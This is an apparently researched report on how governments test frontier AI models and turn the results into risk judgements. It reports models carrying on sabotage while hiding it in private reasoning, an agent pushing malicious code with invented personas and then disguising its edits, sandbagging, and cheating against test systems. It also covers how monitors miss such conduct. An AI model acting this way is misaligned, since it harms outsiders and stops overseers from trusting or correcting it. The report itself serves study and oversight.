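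Evidence from later that month suggests that the White House's request to keep new models from AISI until after American tests was a policy. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. A senior US official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1, which said the company was coordinating with the US government to expand access to more partners, including international ones.

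AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra does not necessarily contradict such a policy, because American agencies may have finished with that model first. It is still unknown whether Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 at the government's request or on its own initiative. The administration reversed the policy in October, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can no longer take early access for granted.

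Anyone relying on British tests can lower their estimate of a model's danger at least slightly if it passes, but they have no such evidence about a model AISI has not seen. AISI's results for earlier Mythos models give some idea of what to expect from a successor, but they don't set an upper limit on its abilities. Restricting Mythos 5.1 to approved partners reduced the number of people who could misuse it, but IT Pro describes the model as having relaxed safeguards, which makes its underlying abilities more important.

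American tests could make up for part of the loss if they were thorough and outsiders could learn the results. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Other critics used the episode to argue for mandatory testing.

### Why developers hold back

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. A stolen copy of a model's weights cannot be recalled, and a helpful-only version would be useful to the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Hurel and colleagues identify seven security risks in outside testing: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, compromised credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. They rate the severity of each risk for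 each of six types of access, which range from sending queries to seeing the model's internals, its training data and the computing infrastructure.

The matrix is useful because it replaces a general argument about trust with specific questions. A company that fears theft can keep the weights and let testers fine-tune the model on the company's computers. If it is worried about persistent access, it can issue credentials that expire when the test ends. Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each to developers, evaluators or both.

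The severity ratings come from expert judgement, not a count of past incidents. They are based on three workshops and further consultations, which involved 39 experts in total. Some of the experts came from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. The paper covers only private evaluation companies and independent researchers, so its ratings may not apply to a state body, which can have stronger security than a small non-profit but is also an attractive target for foreign spies.

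The AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges that its own work creates risks. Testers who remove safeguards or train a model further may end up with something more dangerous than the original. In 2024 AISI said that it divided its staff into groups that see only what they need, used code names for companies and individual tests, and regularly hired specialists to try to break into its systems. Such measures may persuade a developer to share more, but they cannot remove the commercial risk. The information Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment would be valuable to competitors even if no one stole a model.

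Withholding access weakens a test even when the developer has good reason to do it. A company may be right to keep its model's weights from a government team, but without them the team cannot say much about whether the model has backdoors.

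## When models behave differently under test

A test of behaviour is useful only if the model acts in the test as it would in ordinary use. Capability evaluations depend on this less, because one valid success proves that the model has an ability, whether it treated the situation as a test or as real use. A propensity evaluation must determine whether a model will misbehave given the opportunity, which AISI called "a significantly harder scientific problem" in November 2025.

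The assumption can fail in three ways. The model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It may deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. Or it may cheat by using a forbidden method to reach the goal, so that the score measures something other than the intended skill.

Simple arithmetic shows how much evaluation awareness can matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real opportunities but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the test scenarios, then

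measured rate = (1 − a) × real rate

| Share of scenarios recognised | Rate in the test | Chance that 297 independent scenarios all come out clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | less than one in a million |
| 90% | 0.5% | 23% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 86% |

The model would almost certainly fail a test of this size if it recognised none of the scenarios as tests, and would probably pass if it recognised nearly all of them.

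### AISI's search for sabotage

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, describes a test with 297 scenarios. Each simulates a model working as a research agent inside an AI company and carrying out a whole task without human help. Some of the tasks involved adjusting the behaviour and autonomy of hypothetical future models. The scenarios differed in the motive for the research, its method, and whether it threatened the tested model's continued operation. AISI tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

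None of the four models sabotaged the research spontaneously. The automated graders flagged a few cases, but staff read them and judged them to be grading errors. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 hardly ever refused a task. Souly, Kirk and colleagues also found no confirmed sabotage in an earlier round (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*), but two of their four models often refused to take part. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it, so the later result is somewhat more informative.

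In a second test, AISI gave each model a work history in which sabotage had already begun. Another model had written these histories, and AISI cut them off at various points to see whether the tested model would correct the problem or carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. In 65% of the cases where the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it discussed the sabotage in its private reasoning but presented its work as harmless. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5–8%. AISI does not know what causes the difference.

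The second test revealed differences between models that had all scored zero on the first. It is less direct evidence about real use, because a model may never be given a history that already contains sabotage. However, a company that runs several models together could have one take over a task that another had begun to sabotage. UK AISI also thinks a model that continues sabotage may be more likely to start it in situations the first test does not cover, though it describes that link as unclear.

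All four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real deployment data when AISI asked them to. This does not prove that they noticed or acted on the difference while working, but it means that the value of a in the formula above is unknown and could be high. The 1% upper limit that 297 clean trials would normally support therefore applies only to behaviour in scenarios like these. AISI says the result is not enough to conclude that models will never undermine safety work in real conditions.

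### The July 2026 incident

Three months later, an AISI test of hacking ability produced serious misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff were comparing an old cyber range with a new one, in 122 runs with seven models. They had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what a capable attacker could get out of the models.

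In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

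Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine affected runs out of 43 with Mythos 5, or 21%. This is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A faulty prompt also led the agent in some runs to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The prompt does not fully explain the behavior, since the agent acted the same way in other runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

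AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because its general security monitoring picked up traffic through the anonymity network Tor. AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked.

The published evidence does not show that an earlier clean test missed the danger seen in the incident. The April study tested an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for sabotage of safety research, whereas in the incident Mythos 5 attacked outsiders to finish a hacking task. Anthropic had deployed Mythos 5 in June, and AISI's account of the incident does not mention any test of it for this kind of behaviour before then.

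The incident shows that UK AISI had relied on an assumption it had not checked. Staff had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. AISI also admits it was too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved.

### Replaying the attack

AISI and Anthropic analysed the incident separately, sharing findings as they went, and both published on 23 October. For AISI, Järviniemi and colleagues took the worst run and used compaction to summarise it up to just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They rewrote misleading terms in the summary, such as "persona" for a real person, and then added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real human with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary in a simulator without internet access.

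The team also asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the team added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25.

Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The other six often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that it would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depends on the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Even so, the gap is a reason not to test a model's behaviour by interviewing it. Mythos 5, for example, could have told a tester that it shouldn't attack this maintainer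 and then attacked anyway.

Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated. It took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this a form of motivated reasoning. They suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they did not have the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

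A model can also mistake a real situation for a test when its operators have misinformed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In each, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

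### Why newer models looked better

To find out whether the July attack was a freak event, AISI built a larger test. It has 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a defined target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. Another AI model plays the part of the computer systems and websites, so nothing the agent does has any effect outside the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues report how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone who was not part of the challenge:

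| Model | Trials | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The July attack was not a one-off, since six of the eight models tried something similar at least once. The low scores are harder to interpret. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 trials, so its score of 8% may be too low. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles to an attack, so it might behave worse where attacking was easier.

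Opus 5.5 usually held back for a better reason, that the attack was harmful or outside the task. But the recent Anthropic models also raised the possibility that they were in a test of alignment, meaning a test of whether they keep to their instructions and limits, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its trials. Even when the team asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the test was for, it identified a test of alignment only 45% of the time. Its successors may have better values or be better at recognising this kind of test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much each contributed to the models' restraint. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point, although both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested.

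The tests of GPT-6 Astra may instead overstate the risk, because AISI ran them before the model's public release and with its cyber filters off. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, reports that Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, and that its methods included creating fake identities. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, gives a slightly lower rate than the 32% in the October analysis, but the difference is too small to affect the ranking.

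In 89% of trials, however, Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%. A model that believes nothing in the test is real may attack more freely than it would on the real internet, so the test may overstate the danger. Astra's overall attack rate of 32% doesn't show whether this happened. The rate would be 32% if Astra attacked in 36% of the trials where it called the results fake and in none of the others, but also if it attacked in 24% of the trials where it called them fake and in all of the others.

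AISI points out that the attacks broke the limits of the task even if Astra thought they were imaginary, which is a good reason to take them seriously. In July, Mythos 5 had also called its targets simulated when they were real people, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation does little to protect real people. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI has reported that its models state such a belief in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

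OpenAI's own tests were more favourable, and found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both results can be right, because an average over many kinds of restriction may improve while one kind of violation becomes more common. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to state that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

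### Sandbagging

Evaluation awareness mainly threatens tests of behaviour, but sandbagging can also make tests of ability misleading. A model that hides a skill gets the same score as one that lacks it. If the model underperforms every time, more attempts will only narrow the error bar around a score that is too low, as happens with poor elicitation.

Refusals are visible, but a sandbagging model can make plausible mistakes instead. In an AISI exercise published in December 2025, the testers could not reliably tell sandbagging models from ordinary ones.

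There is now some evidence of quiet underperformance outside such exercises. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that Astra underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The finding weakens the assumption that a model will do its best whenever asked, though it does not show that Astra hid abilities in a government test. A testing body that sees a model for two weeks is also less likely to notice underperformance than the company that uses it every day.

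### Cheating

Cheating is much better documented. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines it as a shortcut outside the scope of the task or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. In AISI's cyber tests, models may hack only a specified target, but every model AISI checked sometimes went beyond it. Some searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked other systems, including the one they were running on, or probed the testing software for the answer.

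In one case, staff had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. It failed, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, which suggests to AISI that how a model is trained matters more than its general ability.

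Successful cheating raises a model's score unless the testers catch it, in which case they have to decide how to count the attempt. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks. It solves 30 honestly, fails 50 honestly and gets the answer by cheating in the other 20.

| Treatment of the 20 cheating attempts | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 50% |
| Leave them out | 37.5% |
| Count them as failures | 30% |

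The first figure is too high if the model could not have solved all 20 tasks honestly, and the last is too low if it could have solved any of them. Unsuccessful cheating can also lower a score by using up tokens that the model might have used for a legitimate solution. UK AISI discusses inflated and invalid results but does not estimate this downward effect. The cleanest remedy is to close the loophole and rerun those attempts, but there may not be time for this in a short test. In the worst case, cheating can invalidate an evaluation, and AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

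AISI reads transcripts by hand to check its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, none of them includes successful cheating. This conclusion depends on how well the readers detect cheating. Asking the models is not a reliable alternative, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and said it was wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

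### Remedies for a small team

Improving the simulation takes fewer resources than any other way of making a test more realistic. AISI's 100 challenges came from an automated pipeline, and AISI ran simulations of this kind on GPT-6 Astra before its release, so they can fit into a pre-deployment test. Making them convincing is harder. Testers could discard every trial in which the model states that its tool results are fabricated, but for Astra that would leave only about 33 of 300. Even if those 33 were independent and none showed misbehaviour, they would rule out only misbehaviour rates above about 9%. Astra at least considered that the results might be fabricated in almost all the trials, so discarding those too would leave hardly any.

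Real systems are more convincing but can put outsiders at risk, as the July incident showed. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding finer controls on what agents can reach. These precautions are necessary, although an unusually restricted network may lead a model to suspect that it is being tested. Hiding the tester's identity is difficult too. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an experiment from April 2026 in which an agent in an isolated environment worked out AISI's name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite countermeasures.

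Reading transcripts is probably the best value, because a capability test that a team is already running can also provide evidence about behaviour. A test that looks like an ordinary hacking test also gives a model less reason to fake good behaviour. In July, a network alert led AISI to the attack, and staff then used automated scans and manual review of all the runs to find out what else the agents had done. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour. That would cost about £130,000 at the price of AISI's detailed scan in 2025, which was a little over £3 per transcript, though a simpler search would cost less. Having people read all the transcripts at 40 minutes each would take about 13 working years.

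Automated scans can miss incidents, even at a company with far more staff than a government test team. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of its four incidents but overlooked the set of transcripts containing the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass sent 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, to Claude for closer review, which found no further incidents as serious. A small team can copy this two-stage method, but its scanner should assess what the model did as well as how the model explained it. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the four incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

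Finding out why a model misbehaved takes much more work than noticing that it did. AISI's analysis of the July attack has six authors, drew on unredacted transcripts and discussions with Anthropic, and appeared twelve weeks after the incident. It still could not establish whether later models had improved or had only become better at spotting tests.

Examining a model's internals might help to show whether it behaves better because it suspects a test. In principle, researchers could look for the internal signal that accompanies this suspicion, suppress it, and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. For a closed model, however, this takes specialists and internal access that testing bodies often lack. A small team could ask the developer to run the experiment, but would then depend on the developer's account of its own model.

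## From test scores to a judgement of risk

Even if a test avoids every problem with tokens, access and cheating, its score describes only how one model did on a set of tasks. Risk is how likely people are to be harmed and how badly, which also depends on who would use the model, what they would try to do with it and what would stop them.

### What a score leaves out

The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that it could not translate test results into assessments of risk without "detailed and rigorous risk modelling". A risk model sets out, step by step, how an ability could lead to a particular harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models for cyberattacks. Each combines four factors:

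expected harm per year = N × f × p × D

Here N is the number of attackers, f the attempts each makes in a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D the damage from a success. With 1,000 attackers, two attempts each, a 1% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If an AI model doubles the chance of success, the harm rises to $40 million. If it also doubles the number of attackers and the attempts each makes, the harm rises to $160 million.

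A capability test mainly provides evidence about p. Safeguards can lower the first three factors by denying some attackers the model's help. Society's defences, such as software updates, backups and police work, lower p or D.

Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate, for one of the nine scenarios, how a model's benchmark scores would change each factor. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about the chances of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1 and the other quantities have no such limit. Even so, they agreed least about the factors on which a test provides the least evidence. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet.

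*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) works through a case in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. It sets a threshold that AI meets if it can enable an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and can also help produce attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory.

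| | Before the threshold | After it, with no new protective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Median estimate of 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

The top of each of Righetti's ranges is at least 70 times the bottom, a far larger gap than the sevenfold increase between the two estimates. The increase is probably more reliable than the absolute figures, because both estimates rely on several of the same uncertain assumptions, such as a 20% chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic.

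Somebody must also decide how much risk is too much. Righetti estimates the added harm at about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion, which he says would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Whether a model's benefits could justify such a risk is a question of values that testing cannot settle.

### An inability argument, premise by premise

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to cyberattacks. The template, a joint project of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the British institute, is for an "inability" argument, which holds that a model could not do the dangerous thing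 even without safeguards. This argument depends more directly on negative results from capability tests than any other safety argument does.

The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. It separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones that AI might make possible. For familiar attacks, the developer lists risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model helps a person with technical skills but no security training match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.

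The developer then chooses tasks to represent this danger, such as capture-the-flag challenges, and sets a threshold based on how well people at each skill level perform. If the testers drew out the model's full relevant ability and it still scores below the threshold, the developer concludes that the model cannot provide the dangerous help. The developer needs to test only the easiest paths to harm, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

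Goemans and colleagues wrote for developers and did not consider which premises a short government test could support. The last column below shows how the limits on time, computing and access affect whether such a test could support each premise.

| Premise | Can a short state test support it? |
|---|---|
| The safety case covers every major domain of risk | No |
| Someone would notice new kinds of attack after release and stop them in time | No, this depends on later monitoring |
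| The risk models include the easiest paths to harm | No, but a government may have other evidence |
| The test tasks represent those paths well | No, this takes separate studies |
| The threshold separates harmless help from dangerous help | No, this takes measurements of human performance |
| The test set-ups cover the ways attackers would use the model | Partly |
| The model scored below the threshold | Yes |
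| The testers drew out the model's full relevant ability, and it did not sandbag | Partly, and better for unskilled attackers than for states |

The argument needs all eight premises. If each has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all are true is 43% (0.9⁸). Even if the measured score were certain, this would rise only to 48%. If any premise is false, the argument fails to show that the model is safe, though the model may still be harmless for some other reason.

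A testing body can prepare some of the evidence before a new model arrives. Its experts can check the tasks against real attacks, and it can measure how well people do on the tasks. A state body also has less reason than a developer to choose tasks that the model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues list this kind of selection as a weakness of such arguments.

A positive result means the developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, but it doesn't show that the risk is high. The developer can still argue that safeguards prevent the harm, or that the model will reliably behave well despite being capable of it. Developers of the strongest models now need one of these arguments for cyberattacks, because several of these models have completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

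### A biology trial with 153 novices

In biology, it is especially hard to establish that test tasks represent real danger, because an attacker needs practical skills as well as information. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of virology experts on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models with such scores would help beginners in a real laboratory.

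The study had 153 participants with very little laboratory experience, of whom 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models. They worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials. The five tasks used harmless materials and represented the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

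| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | P = 0.759 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |

The AI group was no more successful on the main measure, but so few people succeeded in either group that the comparison is imprecise. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Given the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

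After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Almost every intermediate step was also reached by more participants in the AI group. These results suggest that AI gave some help, but do not rule out that it gave none.

The trial was more informative about a large absolute increase. A standard 95% interval for the difference between the groups on the core tasks runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. This is evidence against a gain of ten points, Righetti's threshold, for these models and participants. However, the tasks were easier than making influenza, most participants were undergraduates, and nobody had to combine the steps into a complete project. The trial also did not test whether participants could plan an attack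 or avoid the police.

Tests on a computer had suggested a larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This more than threefold increase is above the whole range for a typical laboratory task in the trial. The studies used different tasks, so practical skills alone cannot explain the gap. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that, according to AISI, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with the internet alone. Writing a plan and carrying it out are different skills, and a model may help much more with one than the other.

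Real effects can also exceed test scores. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote programs for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. All three real runs succeeded, a higher rate than in the simulated test. This is probably because people ran each program and showed the model any error messages until the program worked, whereas in the simulation the model did not always check its own work. Three successes are little evidence of reliability, since they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

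### Old models and inexperienced users

The trial began with the best models then available, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, and the strongest models are now more than a year newer than most of those in the trial.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models' age probably mattered. Their team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. This task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA, which needed only a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 participants in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had also requested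 wrong pieces and used those in their experiments. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of these succeeded.

The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. People who made the right choices may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might not have done as well with correct advice. Still, wrong advice explains some of the failures that observers had attributed to a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poor prompts better. Nobody can tell from this alone how much current models would help people in a new trial, but the 2025 result is only weak evidence that they would help little.

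The participants' skill with AI also affected the result. They had only four hours of training with the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. But more frequent use did not predict success at cell culture, so encouraging people to use the models more might not have helped.

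### Why such trials do not fit a testing window

The trial's eight weeks in the laboratory are about twice as long as the 30 days that developers may give the US government under the 2026 executive order. Preparation needed the full attention of four people for more than a year, according to a co-author's post for METR (2026). They had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethical approval and recruit participants. Companies often release a model only days or a few weeks after finishing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

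The trial cost $1.9 million, almost a fifth of the US center's annual budget. LAB-Bench, the set of biology questions that the center used on o1, cost an estimated $2.9 million, but testers can rerun it on each new model for little money. The co-author thinks a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run such a project, is a greater obstacle than cost.

The post proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from model releases, to check what benchmark scores mean. If a trial showed that models with a certain score gave beginners substantial help, testers could treat that score as a warning sign in later models. Each short test would then only need to measure the score. The relationship might change as models and users improve, so the trials would have to continue.

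This plan also assumes that developers can correct a mistake after release. A company can strengthen the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall published weights. The plan would therefore not protect against a dangerous open-weight model released between trials.

### What a clean result leaves uncovered

A test can detect only the dangers it covers. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous in each of three independent areas: cyberattacks, biology and loss of human control. The chance that it is dangerous in at least one area is 27%. If a cyber test that detects 90% of dangerous models finds nothing, that chance falls to 20%. Even a perfect cyber test that found nothing would lower it only to 19%.

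Dangers in different areas are probably somewhat correlated, since models that do well on one benchmark often do well on others. A poor cyber score could therefore slightly lower the estimated danger in biology, but it cannot replace a biology test. The AI Security Institute found that performance varied greatly even between different areas of cybersecurity. The danger of losing control of a model also depends on what the model tends to do, which a test of hacking ability may not reveal.

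Governments have published much less evidence outside cybersecurity. AISI's 2026 posts assessing the abilities of named new models dealt with cyberattacks. Its recent posts on chemistry and biology addressed other questions, such as whether AI agents can rebuild specialised biological tools. AISI may have tested the same models in biology without publishing the results, as it did with o1, but readers cannot take reassurance from results they haven't seen. The new US benchmark also covers only cyber abilities.

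Gaps remain within each area. The trial by Hong and colleagues studied beginners, so it provides little evidence about what an expert team could do with AI. Righetti's risk model leaves out anthrax and attacks by states. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model trained on very different information from any human might find a kind of attack that nobody had thought to test for. Risks that are each acceptable may also add up to an unacceptable one, and Goemans and colleagues require a full safety case to address this.

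### Changes after release

A clean result can become out of date even if the developer never changes the model. Outsiders may build better scaffolding, the kind of change that sharply raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on memory flaws. Cheaper computing may also let more attackers afford long runs.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can increasingly carry out biological design work themselves, where earlier models could only explain how to use the software. This lets less skilled people use specialised tools and lets experts try many more designs. If automated laboratories become common, practical inexperience will be less of an obstacle too. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) already warn against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse, because they think the simplest path to biological misuse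 needs only basic laboratory skills.

Small monthly risks add up. If a model is below the threshold at release and has an independent 3% chance each month of being lifted above it by a new technique, it has a 31% chance of crossing within a year (1 − 0.97¹²). Goemans and colleagues suggest setting thresholds low enough to leave a margin for such improvements. This would help with small gains, but few practical margins would have covered the jump in GPT-4 Turbo's score.

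The template therefore requires the developer, after release, to watch for new forms of attack, revise the safety case when circumstances change, and have an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Even so, harm could happen faster than the developer can respond, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a successful product.

### What governments know that developers do not

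Governments can supply some of the evidence that a short test lacks. Intelligence and security agencies have information about attack methods and hostile groups that companies may not know about. The AI Security Institute considers access to this information one of the main benefits of state testing, since detailed risk models often depend on highly sensitive material.

Classified knowledge is most useful for choosing paths to harm and setting thresholds. A developer that knows only published methods might leave out the easiest attack, so Goemans and colleagues recommend working with national cybersecurity authorities. Classified knowledge could also improve estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, because agencies may know of failed or abandoned attempts that never became public. Righetti had only sparse evidence for the estimate that about 0.3 in a million biologists with a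 doctorate and laboratory training would try to make a virus for an attack in a given year.

State secrets can also improve the test itself. Foreign governments may have private collections of software flaws and could train a stolen or open-weight model on them. If the developer allowed fine-tuning, a testing body with a similar collection could train the model on it to find out what such training would achieve.

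Even the best-informed agency has few biological attacks to learn from, and its files on known groups are little help in assessing someone who would become capable only with AI. If a government finds no serious risk using a classified risk model, outsiders also cannot tell whether it considered the right attackers or set a sensible threshold.

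## How government reports word their findings and how others use them

Very few people see the transcripts of a government test. Everyone else relies on the testing body's report or on a company's, politician's or newspaper's account of it. Official reports therefore contain hedges, statements of what a result does not cover. A useful hedge helps readers judge how far to trust a result and in which direction it is likely to be wrong.

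### The hedges of 2024

US AISI and UK AISI opened their 2024 report on OpenAI's o1 with a disclaimer warning readers not to take the results as an indication of whether any system is "safe or appropriate for release". They called their findings preliminary and partial, and added that judging the size and probability of a risk would require information they had not collected.

That wording would fit a test of almost any model, but other caveats in the report are more specific. Because access was brief, the testers expected users to find techniques that would make o1 perform better. They thought clearer conclusions would need a longer test, more resources, more agent designs and observation of the released model under realistic conditions. The scores are therefore probably too low, though these caveats don't specify how many days the testers had.

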